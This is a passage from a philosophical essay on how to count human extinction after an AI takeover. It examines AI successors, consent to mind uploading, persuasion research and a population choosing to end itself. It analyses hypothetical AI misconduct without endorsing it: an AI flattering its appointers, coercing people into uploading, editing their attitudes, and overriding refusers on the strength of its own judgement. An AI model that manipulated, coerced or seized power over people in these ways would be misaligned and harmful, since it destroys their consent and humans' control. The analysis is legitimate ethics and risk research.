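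Shiller calls his own proposal the extinction of the human race, so he and Torres mean the same thing by "extinction" but disagree about whether it would be bad. Greenblatt could describe the same future, in which people freely hand the world to AIs they have made, as one where humanity survived.

### A successor that persuades its makers

If a successor only has to be chosen, an AI could become one by tricking people into choosing it. Under Greenblatt's condition on successors, appointed AIs still count as having taken over if they are importantly misaligned, for example if the people who appointed them would come to regret it.

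Suppose a world council appoints an AI as humanity's successor in 2050. Ten years later, the AI is doing things that would have horrified the council when it made the appointment, but its members are delighted. The AI is extremely persuasive and has talked to each of them every day. None of them regrets the decision, so the AI counts as a true successor if the test is whether they regret appointing it.

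Greenblatt offered regret only as an example, so he could say that the AI is misaligned whatever the council now thinks. But then he needs another way to tell whether an AI is misaligned. He could ask what the council would think if its members had learned the same facts from someone other than the AI. This test is close to consent on reflection, which he already uses for uploads. It allows an AI to win people over by showing them that its plans work, but not by flattering them or rewiring their brains.

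It doesn't settle every case, because the AI might use only true statements but choose them from millions, leaving out those that would have changed the council's mind. Giving the members every relevant fact would take longer than their lives, and the order in which they heard the facts might affect their conclusion. If two honest teachers could lead the same council to opposite views, there may be no single view it would reach on reflection.

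The makers' regret can also come from their own faults. If they had appointed AIs to keep persecuting a minority and the AIs refused, the makers might bitterly regret their choice. The condition would then count the AIs as misaligned because they were kinder than intended. It depends on whether successors fit their makers' wishes, even if those wishes are bad.

It also matters who the makers are. Suppose twelve people secretly appointed an AI because they wanted a world without anyone else in it, and the AI brought that about. Those twelve would have no regrets. Nobody would say that humanity had chosen its successor, though it might be fair to say that this wasn't an AI takeover, because the AI did what its makers wanted. Greenblatt's condition refers only to the group that appointed the AI.

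Under Greenblatt's wording, an AI that seized power uninvited would still count as having taken over, even if it governed so well that everyone approved on reflection. This is stricter than his rule for uploads, under which approval on reflection is enough. The difference is defensible because the takeover rule is about who took power, while the upload rule is about who was harmed.

### Are digital minds enough?

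The fourth answer doesn't require humans to have chosen anything. Existential Choices, a debate held on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025, adopted this answer. The organiser's reason was that most of the value we can expect from the future is probably in worlds where digital minds matter morally and are flourishing. But the Forum's *Human extinction* page defines the term as the destruction of all members of *Homo sapiens*. A world with flourishing digital minds but no humans would therefore count as extinction under that definition, even though the debate counted it as survival.

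A well-known problem with a definition that requires only intelligence is that it would include beings that feel nothing. Torres describes two worlds that look identical, with people playing music, doing experiments and going to bars, but in the second nobody feels anything. Many of the thinkers Torres criticises would call the second world worthless. If they are right, replacing humanity with unfeeling machines would be no better than leaving nobody at all.

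During discussion of the debate's wording, the organiser considered clarifying that a world with morally valuable digital minds would not count as extinction. Extinction would still include a world in which humans had died out and the AI in charge was intelligent but not conscious or morally valuable.

Another participant objected that this put a judgement about moral value into the definition. They thought this might be acceptable for moral realists, who believe that moral questions have correct answers, but that anti-realists might still disagree about what counted as extinction even if they agreed about everything else. The participant also asked what would happen if some small part of the AI had a little moral value, and suggested basing the debate on the philosopher William MacAskill's typology of futures instead.

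The objection is good, and it partly applies to moral realists too. Even if there is a correct answer about which minds matter, nobody can look it up, and it may be just as hard to find out whether an AI is conscious as whether an upload is. It is also unclear how much moral value is enough. Suppose the paperclip AI runs a thousand contented, conscious programs to manage its mines. If any amount of moral value is enough, humanity counts as having survived because of those programs. If more is needed, someone has to decide how much, which is another moral judgement.

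The organiser later added a note about a future in which conscious AIs have killed all the humans but live good lives. Under the debate's definition, this would not count as extinction. The organiser called the scenario odd but said that, for the week's purposes, it would be treated as "a feature not a bug".

It is also unclear why the civilisation has to come from Earth. In the online discussion of "doom", someone asked about aliens with moral worth who exterminate humanity while living under a cruel regime, but later spread to the stars and live happily. If a flourishing civilisation is all that matters, this future is as good as one in which conscious AIs kill us and flourish. Yet the debate's definition counts the alien case as extinction and the AI case as survival. Anyone defending that difference has to say that the AIs are our kin in a way the aliens are not, even though both killed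 everyone. This is the same kind of partiality that Finneron-Burns used to defend human bodies, extended to machines because humans built them.

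## Can consent decide whether something counts as death?

Under Greenblatt's definition, consent settles whether someone has died, at least for uploads and for people whom an AI has radically changed. Ordinarily, consent doesn't change whether someone has died. If a volunteer in a drug trial knowingly accepts the risks and dies of a reaction to the drug, nobody has wronged her, but the researchers still have to report her death.

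The objection to his definition can be set out in steps:

1. Consent affects whether an act wrongs someone. A surgeon and a mugger may both cut a man open, and his agreement is what makes the surgeon's act permissible.
2. Whether someone still exists after an act depends on what the act did to them.
3. A machine could scan two people in exactly the same way, one of them willing and the other not.
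4. Since the machine did the same thing to both, either both survive or both die.
5. So consent can't turn a death into a survival, and refusal can't turn a survival into a death.

The second step is the most open to challenge. The biological view, the wide psychological view and the further-fact view all support it, because none of them makes survival depend on consent. The step is less secure for self-modification, since Ruth's intention to change may help connect her to the woman she becomes. Greenblatt's definition can't be defended that way for uploading, because consenting to a scan doesn't improve how well it preserves a person's memories.

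### Two replies

One reply is that a risk estimate should count harms, regardless of whether the person survives in a metaphysical sense. Redwood Research's notes include, among the causes of death in a takeover, an AI doing something to people "that is effectively killing them". The word "effectively" suggests that Greenblatt is counting outcomes as bad as death. This is a sensible thing to count, because someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a takeover mainly wants to know how much people stand to lose.

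But consent doesn't remove harm either. The volunteer in the drug trial lost her life, and her signature only meant that she had no complaint against the researchers. If destructive scanning is fatal, a woman who agrees to it because she expects to wake up in a computer loses as much as one whom an AI forces into it. Her agreement is evidence that she expected to benefit, but she could be wrong.

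The other reply applies where identity is indeterminate. When a band splits up and two of its four members resume playing under the old name, there may be no fact about whether it is the same band, and it seems reasonable to let the members decide. If Parfit is right that some questions about survival have no answer, a person's own view could settle them in a similar way, so that an upload of Ada would be Ada if she regards uploads as herself.

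This reply works only if the facts leave the question open. If people are animals, a destructive scan kills them whatever they think about it. It also makes survival depend on what a person *believes* about uploading, which can differ from whether she consents to it.

| | Consents to the scan | Refuses, and would never accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the upload will be her | Survives on both rules | Dies under Greenblatt's rule, survives by her own view |
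| Believes the scan will kill her | Survives under Greenblatt's rule, dies by her own view | Dies on both rules |

The father who expects the scan to kill him but goes ahead for his children's sake belongs in the lower left cell. Greenblatt's rule counts him as a survivor, but he would disagree. A woman who is furious that an AI uploaded her by force belongs in the upper right cell. The rule counts her as dead, even though she is certain that she is still herself.

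Counting harms is therefore the better defence of Greenblatt's rule, but it supports the rule only as an approximation. The approximation works when people's consent is a good guide to what they stand to lose, which depends on the quality of the consent.

### What valid consent would require

Medical ethics has the most developed account of valid consent. An encyclopedia entry, *Informed Consent*, lists the usual elements as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the consent itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats consent as a condition of legitimacy, so doctors may not carry out a substantial procedure on a capable adult without it, even if the procedure would help her. Consent needs to be more thorough when a procedure is riskier, has a greater impact or is more controversial, and when the practitioner has a conflict of interest and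 nobody is supervising. All of these conditions would hold if an AI uploaded people after seizing power.

Courts have used three standards for what a doctor must tell a patient: what doctors conventionally mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this particular patient would want to know given her own idea of a good life. The third standard fits uploading best, because uploading has no disclosure conventions yet and reasonable people disagree about what matters in it. One person may need to hear about the soul, and another about who will own the server, how many copies will run and whether she can leave.

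Experts dispute the most important fact a person would need to understand before consenting to uploading, which is whether they would survive it. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010) presents brain preservation followed by uploading as "a cure for death", but more than half of the philosophers in the 2020 survey answered that uploading is death. Anyone seeking honest consent would have to tell people that nobody knows whether the procedure kills everyone who undergoes it or no one.

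If a heart operation kills two patients in a hundred, surgeons can learn this by counting deaths, and their estimate improves with every patient. Counting can't measure the risk that uploading kills people, because every upload will remember lying down in the scanner and report that it worked, whether or not the original person survived. The Stanford entry notes that bioethicists accept patients' consent even when the science is too young for a treatment's side effects to be known. Further research usually helps identify side effects, but it may not help us learn whether uploads are the original people.

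Consent might still be valid. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that a person can validly consent without understanding everything that ought to be disclosed to her. Other philosophers hold that she only needs to know that her understanding is poor and want to go ahead anyway. By either standard, Ada could consent to uploading as a gamble on her survival. But a forecaster can't use her consent as a reason to count her as having survived.

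*Decision-Making Capacity* (Hawkins and Charland, 2008) explains that the law in many Western jurisdictions presumes that adults can make their own medical decisions. The level of capacity a patient needs may depend on the procedure, so agreeing to an upload could require more than agreeing to a blood test. But a patient only has to reach that level, and she doesn't lose her right to refuse if her surgeon becomes more intelligent. Similarly, a superintelligent AI might think that no human understands enough to decide, but its greater intelligence wouldn't take away a person's right to refuse.

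Consent must be voluntary, which means free of coercion. In medical research, participants can also withdraw at any time, and arguably nobody can validly give up that right. A destructive scan can't be undone, so the nearest thing to withdrawal would be a right for the upload to move elsewhere, have a body built or end its own run. If an upload has none of these rights and belongs to whoever runs it, its position is close to slavery, and no one can validly consent to slavery.

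### Choices that nobody can imagine beforehand

Even perfect disclosure might leave out what a person most wants to know. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, summarises her book on this problem with a story in which Dracula offers to make you a vampire. You have only a few moments to decide, the offer won't be repeated, and the change is permanent. Your friends who have accepted are delighted with their new lives, and they say you can't understand what it is like until you have done it.

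Becoming a vampire is *epistemically transformative*, because only the experience can teach you what it is like. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the small-scale example of durian, a fruit whose smell no description conveys to someone who has never tried it. Becoming a vampire is also *personally transformative*, because it changes your core preferences. You therefore can't decide whether to become one by imagining your future life and asking whether you would like it, since you don't know what that life is like or what you will like by then.

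Paul thinks that ordinary choices, such as having a child or emigrating, can have the same structure. If they do, strictly requiring people to imagine the outcome would invalidate consent to much of ordinary life. Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, argue that informed consent is inadequate for such decisions in medicine, where the doctor also has far more power and expertise than the patient. Defenders of informed consent reply that a doctor who has explained everything honestly and treated the patient fairly has done enough.

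Paul's problem arises when people choose based on what the new life would be like. A dying woman might instead upload so that her daughter won't lose her mother, and someone else might refuse because his religion forbids it. Both can act on those reasons without knowing how it feels to be a program.

Uploading also differs from Paul's cases because the person who chooses it may not survive to learn whether she chose well. Paul says that after a transformation you are, strictly speaking, the same person, so the new vampire can at least find out whether he made a good choice. If a scan kills Ada, somebody else discovers what it is like to be an upload.

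Paul points out that vampires' testimony may be unreliable, because vampires have a reputation for manipulation and Dracula's kiss may have twisted their desires. Testimony from ten billion contented uploads would have the same problem. They would know more about being an upload than anyone else, but the process they recommend might have caused their contentment.

### Death, a poor life or a rich upload

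The most direct discussion of consent to uploading after a takeover is in the comments under Greenblatt's post, which are preserved in a copy of the Redwood Research notes. One commenter described an AI that has manoeuvred humanity into choosing between dying, living on at some given standard of living, and being uploaded to live perhaps a thousand times better. In this scenario, most people choose the upload on reflection.

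The commenter called this "pretty ambiguous consent at best". They thought most fully informed people wouldn't regard the uploads as dead, but most people with their present beliefs would consider the outcome more like death than not. They suggested polling the public. They also doubted that a slightly kind AI would keep people exactly as they are, because that is only one of the many things a kind AI might do.

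Greenblatt answered that it is "kinda messy" how to think about uploads that people didn't agree to but are fine with after some reflection, especially if the AI uploaded them because it knew they would be. He added that counting every upload without informed consent as a death wouldn't change his numbers much. He disagreed about the narrow target because he thinks it would be fairly natural for an AI to avoid uploading people who consider it death, unless there were no better options, since keeping them physically alive would take only slightly more resources.

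Later, the commenter wasn't sure that most people would, or should, prefer to stay biological once they understood the situation, and suggested that an AI might reasonably think it knew better than they did what they would want after about a month's thought. Greenblatt said he was tempted not to call an outcome death if people would be fine with it on reflection, but that "it seems like a mess" and wasn't very important either way. Yet earlier in the exchange he had raised some of his estimates and said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction accounted for much of the change.

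His replies are mostly about uploads without consent and how likely such uploads are. They don't settle whether the people in the three-option case, who agreed, gave valid consent.

Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off than she is, or than she *should* be, unless she agrees. By the first standard, offering people an upload after the takeover isn't coercion, because they already face death or poverty and the upload improves their position. But they should never have been in that position, and the choice looks a lot like "your money or your life" when we compare it with the lives the AI took from them.

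Consent can be valid even when there are no good alternatives. A patient whose only alternative to death is a very unpleasant drug can still validly agree to take it. Validity seems to depend on how the better options disappeared. *Coercive Wage Offers* discusses David Zimmerman's test, under which an offer is coercive if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a feasible situation that the recipient would much prefer. Zimmerman imagines a factory owner who kidnaps a man, abandons him on an island and then offers him a terrible job there. A rival owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad one. Zimmerman holds that both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him.

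By this test the commenter's AI coerces people, because it arranged the situation that makes uploading attractive. If aliens arrived after the takeover and offered to upload the survivors on the same terms, they would not be coercing anyone.

Lawrence Alexander objects that Zimmerman's test counts too many offers as coercive. Under it, nearly every wage offer would be coercive, because employers could always hand over all their capital to their workers, who would prefer that. Similarly, an AI that controls the galaxy could always give people more, so even a very generous offer from it might count as coercion. The objection has less force when the AI took away what people already had, because we can see that it left them worse off without asking what else it might have given them.

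An offer can take unfair advantage of people without coercing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains that a deal can exploit someone and still leave both sides better off. In John Locke's example, a merchant who usually sells anchors for £100 charges £5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. The AI might be in the merchant's position. The commenter pointed out that uploads would be easier than biological people to trade to a wide range of alien buyers, so the AI could gain a valuable stock of copies from people who had no alternative.

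How ambiguous the consent is depends mostly on the middle option, staying biological. The choice to upload means much more if people could have stayed biological and lived decently than if staying meant a crowded shelter. Greenblatt estimates that giving humans an entire star in the long run would take a negligible share of the AI's resources. If he is right, an AI that offered biological people only a poor life for centuries would be keeping them poor when it could easily do otherwise, and the enormous gap between the two lives would be partly a form of pressure.

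None of this shows that the uploads are dead. The captain who pays £5,000 has a strong complaint against the merchant, but he is still alive. If uploading preserves people, someone coerced into it is a victim but still alive, and if it doesn't, uploading kills even people who choose it freely.

### Agreement beforehand and approval on reflection

Doctors already rely on a kind of hypothetical consent. When an unconscious patient needs urgent surgery and nobody knows her wishes, they operate on the assumption that she would have agreed. But they may not use that assumption to override a decision she has made. Accepted practice forbids doctors to force a safe operation on a capable patient who refuses it, even if she has misunderstood the facts and there is no time to correct her.

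Greenblatt's rule accepts approval on reflection as well as agreement beforehand, so a predicted change of mind can outweigh an actual refusal. This would be much more permissive than medical ethics if an AI followed it as a rule for how to act, but it is more reasonable as a rule for counting harms. Doctors who operate on a woman by force have wronged her, but they may have done her little harm on balance if she is later glad of it for good reasons.

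If harm is what matters, though, prior consent should not be enough. A man might sign up for uploading after a bad week when he would have refused if he had thought about it for a month. He survives under Greenblatt's rule because he consented, but he would count as dead under a rule based on reflection alone.

It also matters whether the original Ada reflects before the scan or her upload reflects afterwards. The upload has a reason to approve, because it would not be running without the scan. Many people are glad to exist although their parents met only because of a war, but that doesn't make the war harmless to those who died in it. An upload's approval is therefore weak evidence that the original lost nothing.

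An AI could also manufacture the approval. In the crudest case, an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it, and Greenblatt counts this as death. His rule for modifications requires informed consent and makes no exception for approval on reflection, so the case still counts as death even if the rewired people say they are happy.

The rules are more likely to miss a smaller edit. Suppose an AI scans Ada against her will and changes one attitude in the file, her horror of being an upload. She keeps her memories, friendships and temper, so she hasn't become an extremely different person, and she might not have considered losing one attitude as bad as death. The edit may therefore not count as death under the rule for modifications. The upload may not count as death either, because the person who wakes up is fine with being an upload.

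The rule must also require that the *unedited* person would have approved. This excludes Ada's case and the rewired population, but it makes the test harder to apply. Once the AI has scanned and edited everyone, no unedited people are left to ask, and the AI may have the only reliable record of what they would have thought.

### How persuasive AI already is

An AI may not need to edit people to change their views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human (without being told which), and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured each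 persuader's effect against a non-political chat with an AI.

| Human persuaders | Their advantages | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | A £10 bonus for the best tenth | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Practice, and prizes of up to £1,000 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Choice of topics and about eight hours of paid research | 4.6 |
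| 19 professional canvassers | A median of about 10,000 career conversations | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7.

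The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

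That is a serious problem for the understanding condition. A person who approves of uploading after an AI has given her dozens of claims about it may feel well informed whether or not the claims were true. Ordinary people would also be poorly placed to resist, because the AI's lead over humans was larger among participants who knew less about the issue, and few people know much about uploading.

The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was gone after about four and a half months. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers about policy, and persuading someone to undergo a procedure she thinks will kill her may be much harder. But an AI that had taken over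 could be far more persuasive than these models and could talk to people every day.

The results suggest some practical tests of whether approval is genuine. People could hear the case for uploading slowly, in short messages, with an independent adviser checking the claims. They could then spend a year without contact with the AI before anyone asked for their decision. Approval after this process would be much stronger evidence of real consent than approval at the end of a conversation. An AI that cared about real consent could offer the process with little effort, and a refusal would give people a reason to doubt its intentions.

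### Children, refusers and believers

About a quarter of the world's people are under fifteen, so any estimate that relies on consent has to account for them. The law sometimes lets children who meet certain criteria decide for themselves, but otherwise a parent usually decides. Parents can consent to heart surgery for a baby because nearly everyone accepts that the baby who wakes up is still their baby. They can't rely on such a consensus for uploading, and their own belief that uploads are the original people isn't evidence of what the baby thinks.

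Consent on reflection seems to fit children better, because we can ask what they would think as adults, but their answer would probably depend on how they were raised. A child who grows up as an upload will probably regard this as normal and be glad of it, while the same child raised in a human body might have been horrified. If there is time, it is best to wait, because destructive scanning can't be reversed and the child can still choose to upload at twenty. If the child is dying and can't wait, the parents are in much the same position as anyone choosing an experimental treatment.

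Even if 99% of eight billion people chose to upload, 80 million would refuse, and the majority can't consent on their behalf. A brain scan is far more intrusive than a new speed limit, which governments can impose without asking each driver. An AI that presumed consent unless people objected would need to make objecting easy and respect the objections.

People who refuse to upload can come under pressure even if the AI leaves them alone. Their friends and doctors will have uploaded, and their families may beg them to follow. In a related argument about voluntary euthanasia, the philosopher David Velleman said that having the option can expose patients to pressure from their families to use it. Someone who uploads after ten lonely years has consented in some sense, though perhaps without ever having agreed to the changes that left them lonely.

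Refusers also matter very differently under these definitions. If the AI leaves those 80 million people alive, only their survival keeps humans from being extinct under the Metaculus rules, whereas humanity would have survived without them under Greenblatt's rule. If the AI scans them by force, his rule could count only them as dead, except for any who would agree to the scan on reflection.

Some people will refuse uploading on religious grounds. A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that many religious people who hope their souls will live on would rather die than let an AI upload them and trade them to aliens to keep in a zoo. A close parallel in medicine is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life. Doctors must respect her refusal even if they think her belief is false, and even if her faith doesn't say that a forced transfusion would damn her.

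The phrase "on reflection" is ambiguous when applied to a woman who believes that uploading ends her soul's life. If she reflects with her faith intact, she will never accept the upload, so under Greenblatt's rule, uploading her counts as death. If reflection includes correcting her mistakes, someone has to decide whether her belief in the soul is one of them. An AI that was sure there are no souls could conclude that she would accept uploading if she knew better and scan her on that basis, replacing her judgement with its own on the question that made her refuse.

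## Is it extinction if everyone knowingly chooses to stop?

Unlike most people who agree to be uploaded, people who choose to stop don't expect to wake up afterwards, and it is clear without a theory of identity that they die. The dispute is over whether an estimate of extinction risk should include an ending that everyone chose.

Suppose that 150 years after an AI takeover, eight billion people are living comfortably on Earth. A yearly treatment keeps them from ageing, and the AI doesn't threaten them or lie to them. Over the next few decades, all of them decide that they have lived long enough. They stop the treatment, have no children, grow old and die. *Homo sapiens* has ended, but Greenblatt would not count this as extinction, because the people made an informed decision and could have gone on.

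### Dying, having no children and outvoting people

If nobody has children, people who age will die out within about a century. If people didn't age, humanity would end only if all eight billion chose both to stop having children and to die. A reason for one choice may not be a reason for the other. For example, a man who is tired of life after two hundred years has no obvious reason to mind if his neighbour has a daughter.

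People could knowingly choose not to have children without anyone deciding that humanity should end. Every couple might hope that the species will continue but prefer to leave child-rearing to others. Greenblatt's footnote refers to humans deciding to cease, which describes a population that discussed extinction and agreed to it. It is less clear that the footnote covers a population that died out because each couple separately decided not to have children.

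A vote is different again because some people lose it. If 99.9% of the eight billion vote to stop, eight million people still want to go on, more than enough to rebuild. The majority could end humanity only by killing them or preventing them from having children. Greenblatt's exclusion shouldn't cover either case, since the last people to die would never have decided to cease.

A chosen ending therefore requires everyone to choose it, and without a vote each person must do so separately. Suppose nobody is born and the same share of the remaining people opts out each year. For the population to fall from eight billion to one person within 300 years, the limit Greenblatt sets, that share would have to be a little over 7%. At 1% a year, nearly 400 million people would still be alive after 300 years.

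### Can a life be long enough?

Bernard Williams thought that anyone would eventually run out of reasons to live. His essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drinks an elixir that keeps her at 37 for 300 years. By then her life is dull and empty, so she refuses the next dose and soon dies. Williams considered her refusal rational.

His argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of desire, as Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, explain. *Conditional* desires, such as the desire for water, matter to us only on the assumption that we will be alive. *Categorical* desires give us a reason to be alive, for example to see our children grow up or to finish a novel. Slightly simplified, their reconstruction goes like this:

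1. Given enough time, a person will satisfy each of her categorical desires or lose interest in it.
2. After that, she will either be intolerably bored or have acquired completely new categorical desires.
3. If she is bored, she has no reason to go on.
4. If her desires are completely new, her character has changed so much that she has no reason *now* to want that future.
5. So there is some point beyond which she now has no reason to live.

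John Martin Fischer gives the best-known reply to the first step, separating self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Climbing Everest once may be enough, but people go on enjoying their favourite song for decades if they don't play it on a loop. A life with enough repeatable pleasures, well spaced, need never become dull. Shelly Kagan doubts this. He imagines someone who has seen billions of incredible works of art and finds that new ones no longer engage them afresh. Christopher Belshaw answers that people forget, and you can't be bored by your twentieth *Hamlet* if you don't remember the other nineteen.

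The fourth step, which would apply to Ruth and her thirty operations, seems weaker. David Benatar objects that it proves too much. Pereira and Timmerman mention that one of them wanted to be a professional footballer as a child and had no idea what a philosopher did. By Williams's reasoning, that child had no reason to grow up. Sophie-Grace Chappell adds that a person's projects overlap like the threads in a rope, so a thirty-year-old can have reason to care about herself at a thousand. Others reply that a person can still lose her identity through slow change.

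Williams's argument doesn't require anyone to live for ever, although philosophers usually discuss it under the heading of immortality. IEET describes Samuel Scheffler's observation that a person with a limited stock of categorical desires will exhaust it in a finite time. The argument therefore applies to all abnormally long lives, including those of the eight billion.

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 44.9% of those who answered would choose immortality, 41.3% would not, and 13.6% gave some other answer. But the question didn't specify whether they could later choose to die. An endless life that you can never end is a worse offer than Elina's, which she could end by declining a dose. Some of the 41.3% might accept a few thousand years of life if they could end it when they wanted.

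Even if Williams is right, his argument explains only why each of the eight billion might stop taking the treatment. It gives them no reason to leave nobody behind, because a newborn child has not yet exhausted what makes life interesting. If boredom were the only problem, they could have children and then die, as people always have.

### Would a painless ending wrong anyone?

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, destroy rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She approaches the question as a contractualist, holding that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it, so someone must have a complaint. She concludes that only the last two reasons, the harms to existing people,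 count.

On this view, a unanimous and painless ending seems to wrong nobody, because all eight billion people who die have chosen it. But each person would have to accept the end of society as well as their own death. A woman could be content to die and still be distressed as the schools and concert halls close around her, which would give her a complaint of the fourth kind.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge the assumption that merely possible people have no complaint about never being born. They argue that Finneron-Burns's theory leaves room for such people to have a claim to exist. If so, an agreement among everyone alive would leave out others with a stake in the decision. Such claims would have odd consequences in ordinary life, however. A couple who stopped at two children would owe a justification to the other children they could have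 had.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, gives a reason to object to extinction even if it harms no one. He contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other, which he favours, is that humanity has *final* value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such value is to sustain what has it. By this standard, the eight billion would be letting something valuable lapse even if they were content, much as the last speakers of a language would if they all agreed not to teach it. It is harder to say how much this reason weighs against the wishes of everyone alive, or whether it could require anyone to have a child they didn't want.

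Frick also discusses the intuition of neutrality, the idea that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome's "greediness objection" shows why this doesn't imply that the world would be better if people stopped having children, even if raising them is a burden. Suppose numbers measure how well a life goes, and adding a child at any level from 1 to 100 is neutral.

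| Option | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| Have no child | 10 | – |
| Have a child with a poor life | 10 | 1 |
| Make a sacrifice and have a child with a wonderful life | 9 | 100 |

The third option is better than the second, because the parent loses 1 and the child gains 99. By the intuition of neutrality, the second is no worse than the first, so the third can't be worse than the first either. Yet compared with the first, the third leaves the parent worse off and only adds a child. Adding the child was supposed to count for nothing, but here it offsets the parent's loss. Someone who relies on neutrality can therefore say that stopping is no worse than going on, but not that it is better, even when children would be a burden.

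### What people want from successors

In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that it doesn't matter from an impersonal point of view when humanity disappears, but that it matters to particular people, who want successors to think about them and their work. He regards this wish as part of a good life, but thinks other concerns can override it, for instance if the successors would suffer badly.

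On Lenman's account, people who no longer want heirs have lost the usual reason to have them. But earlier generations wanted heirs. They wrote symphonies and endowed libraries, hoping that people would still use them centuries later. If all eight billion people now alive chose to stop, they would disappoint all of those generations at once. That counts against stopping if the wishes of the dead matter at all, though few people would say it obliges a stranger to have a child.

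Scheffler thinks we depend on later generations much more than we realise. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines that everyone on Earth becomes infertile but nobody dies early. He expects that many people would lose heart, and that cancer research and other work would seem pointless. If he is right, in some ways the future existence of people we will never meet matters more to us than our own survival.

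Scheffler's conjecture makes a painless ending harder to believe in. If the eight billion are untroubled, either the conjecture is false of them or they had already lost heart before they chose. People who don't age can perhaps partly serve as their own successors, but only while they plan to go on living, since a researcher must then be able to expect to finish a 500-year project herself.

The choices also aren't independent. The first person to give up the treatment leaves behind eight billion people. Someone who gives it up when 300 people are left has lost her colleagues, her audience and most of her friends, and she might have gone on happily if the others had. Her choice is informed, but everyone else's choices had already made her options worse.

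### The lost future

Bostrom and Ord think extinction is bad mainly because of the future it prevents. If eight billion people a century would have lived for another million years, stopping now prevents 80 trillion lives. The feelings of the last eight billion hardly affect a total of that size, so on their view a unanimous, painless ending is almost as bad as extinction by an asteroid. Bostrom allows an exception if people are right that it is better not to exist.

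Da Silva (2015), in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction*, argues that sufficiently large gains to the present generation could make up for the loss. With these figures, each of the eight billion would have to gain as much as 10,000 ordinary lives contain. That would be absurd for people who live to eighty, but less so for people who don't age, because one life of a million years is as long as 10,000 lives of a century. The eight billion could then live as many years as 80 trillion new people would, without having any children. Whether those years would be as good as 80 trillion new lives depends on whether Williams is right about boredom.

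In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against Frick that our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. Owen Clifton, in an abstract posted by Queen's University, raises a difficulty for the utilitarian version of this view, which adds up happiness. A trillion people in a crowded tyranny, with lives worth 1 each, have twice as much total happiness as ten billion people in a utopia, with lives worth 50 each. Yet giving up the utopia seems terrible, and much worse than giving up the tyranny.

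If Clifton is right, we can't judge a chosen ending without knowing what people turned down. After an AI takeover, that might not be much. Humans would already have lost control of the stars and of nearly all the resources that Bostrom and Ord care about, and would have only what the AI allowed them. Most of humanity's potential would have been lost at the takeover, and the decision to stop 150 years later would give up only what was left.

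### Extinct, but perhaps not a risk

If everyone knowingly chose to end humanity, the result could be counted as extinction rather than survival and still be left out of estimates of AI catastrophe. Similarly, when shareholders agree to wind up a solvent company, it is removed from the register of companies but not counted as a bankruptcy.

If everyone knowingly chose to end humanity, the result would still be extinction, since no humans would remain and they would leave no descendants. Whether to include that outcome in a risk estimate is a separate question that depends on what the estimate is for. Greenblatt says he won't consider such an ending extinction, which is hard to defend as a description. He only needs the weaker claim that it doesn't belong in his estimate.

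In a 2026 online discussion of Greenblatt's estimates, Vasco Grilo wrote that he liked the exclusion of a chosen ending "because it would not be obviously bad". Philosophers disagree enough that this is true, but an outcome can be very bad without being obviously bad, and uncertainty about whether something is bad isn't normally a reason to give it no weight. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a chosen ending and thinks there is an even chance that the choice would be a terrible mistake. She then believes there is a 2% chance of a terrible mistake, which the exclusion removes from her estimate.

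A better defence is that Greenblatt is estimating the extinction that an AI takeover causes. If people could have continued but freely decide to stop, the ending is their doing, though this defence works only if the decision really was theirs.

### A choice that nobody can take back

Even a free decision to stop could be wrong about the value of life, and nobody would be left to correct it. Earlier generations were confidently wrong about slavery, but later ones could correct them. If the eight billion go on, their descendants can still choose to stop in a thousand years.

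The need to keep humanity's options open is a strong argument against a collective decision to stop, but a much weaker one against many separate decisions. Humanity can keep its options open without making any particular person stay alive, as long as some people are willing to go on living and have children. If nobody is willing, the only way to do so is to force people to live or to have children, which would be worse than many of the mistakes it might prevent.

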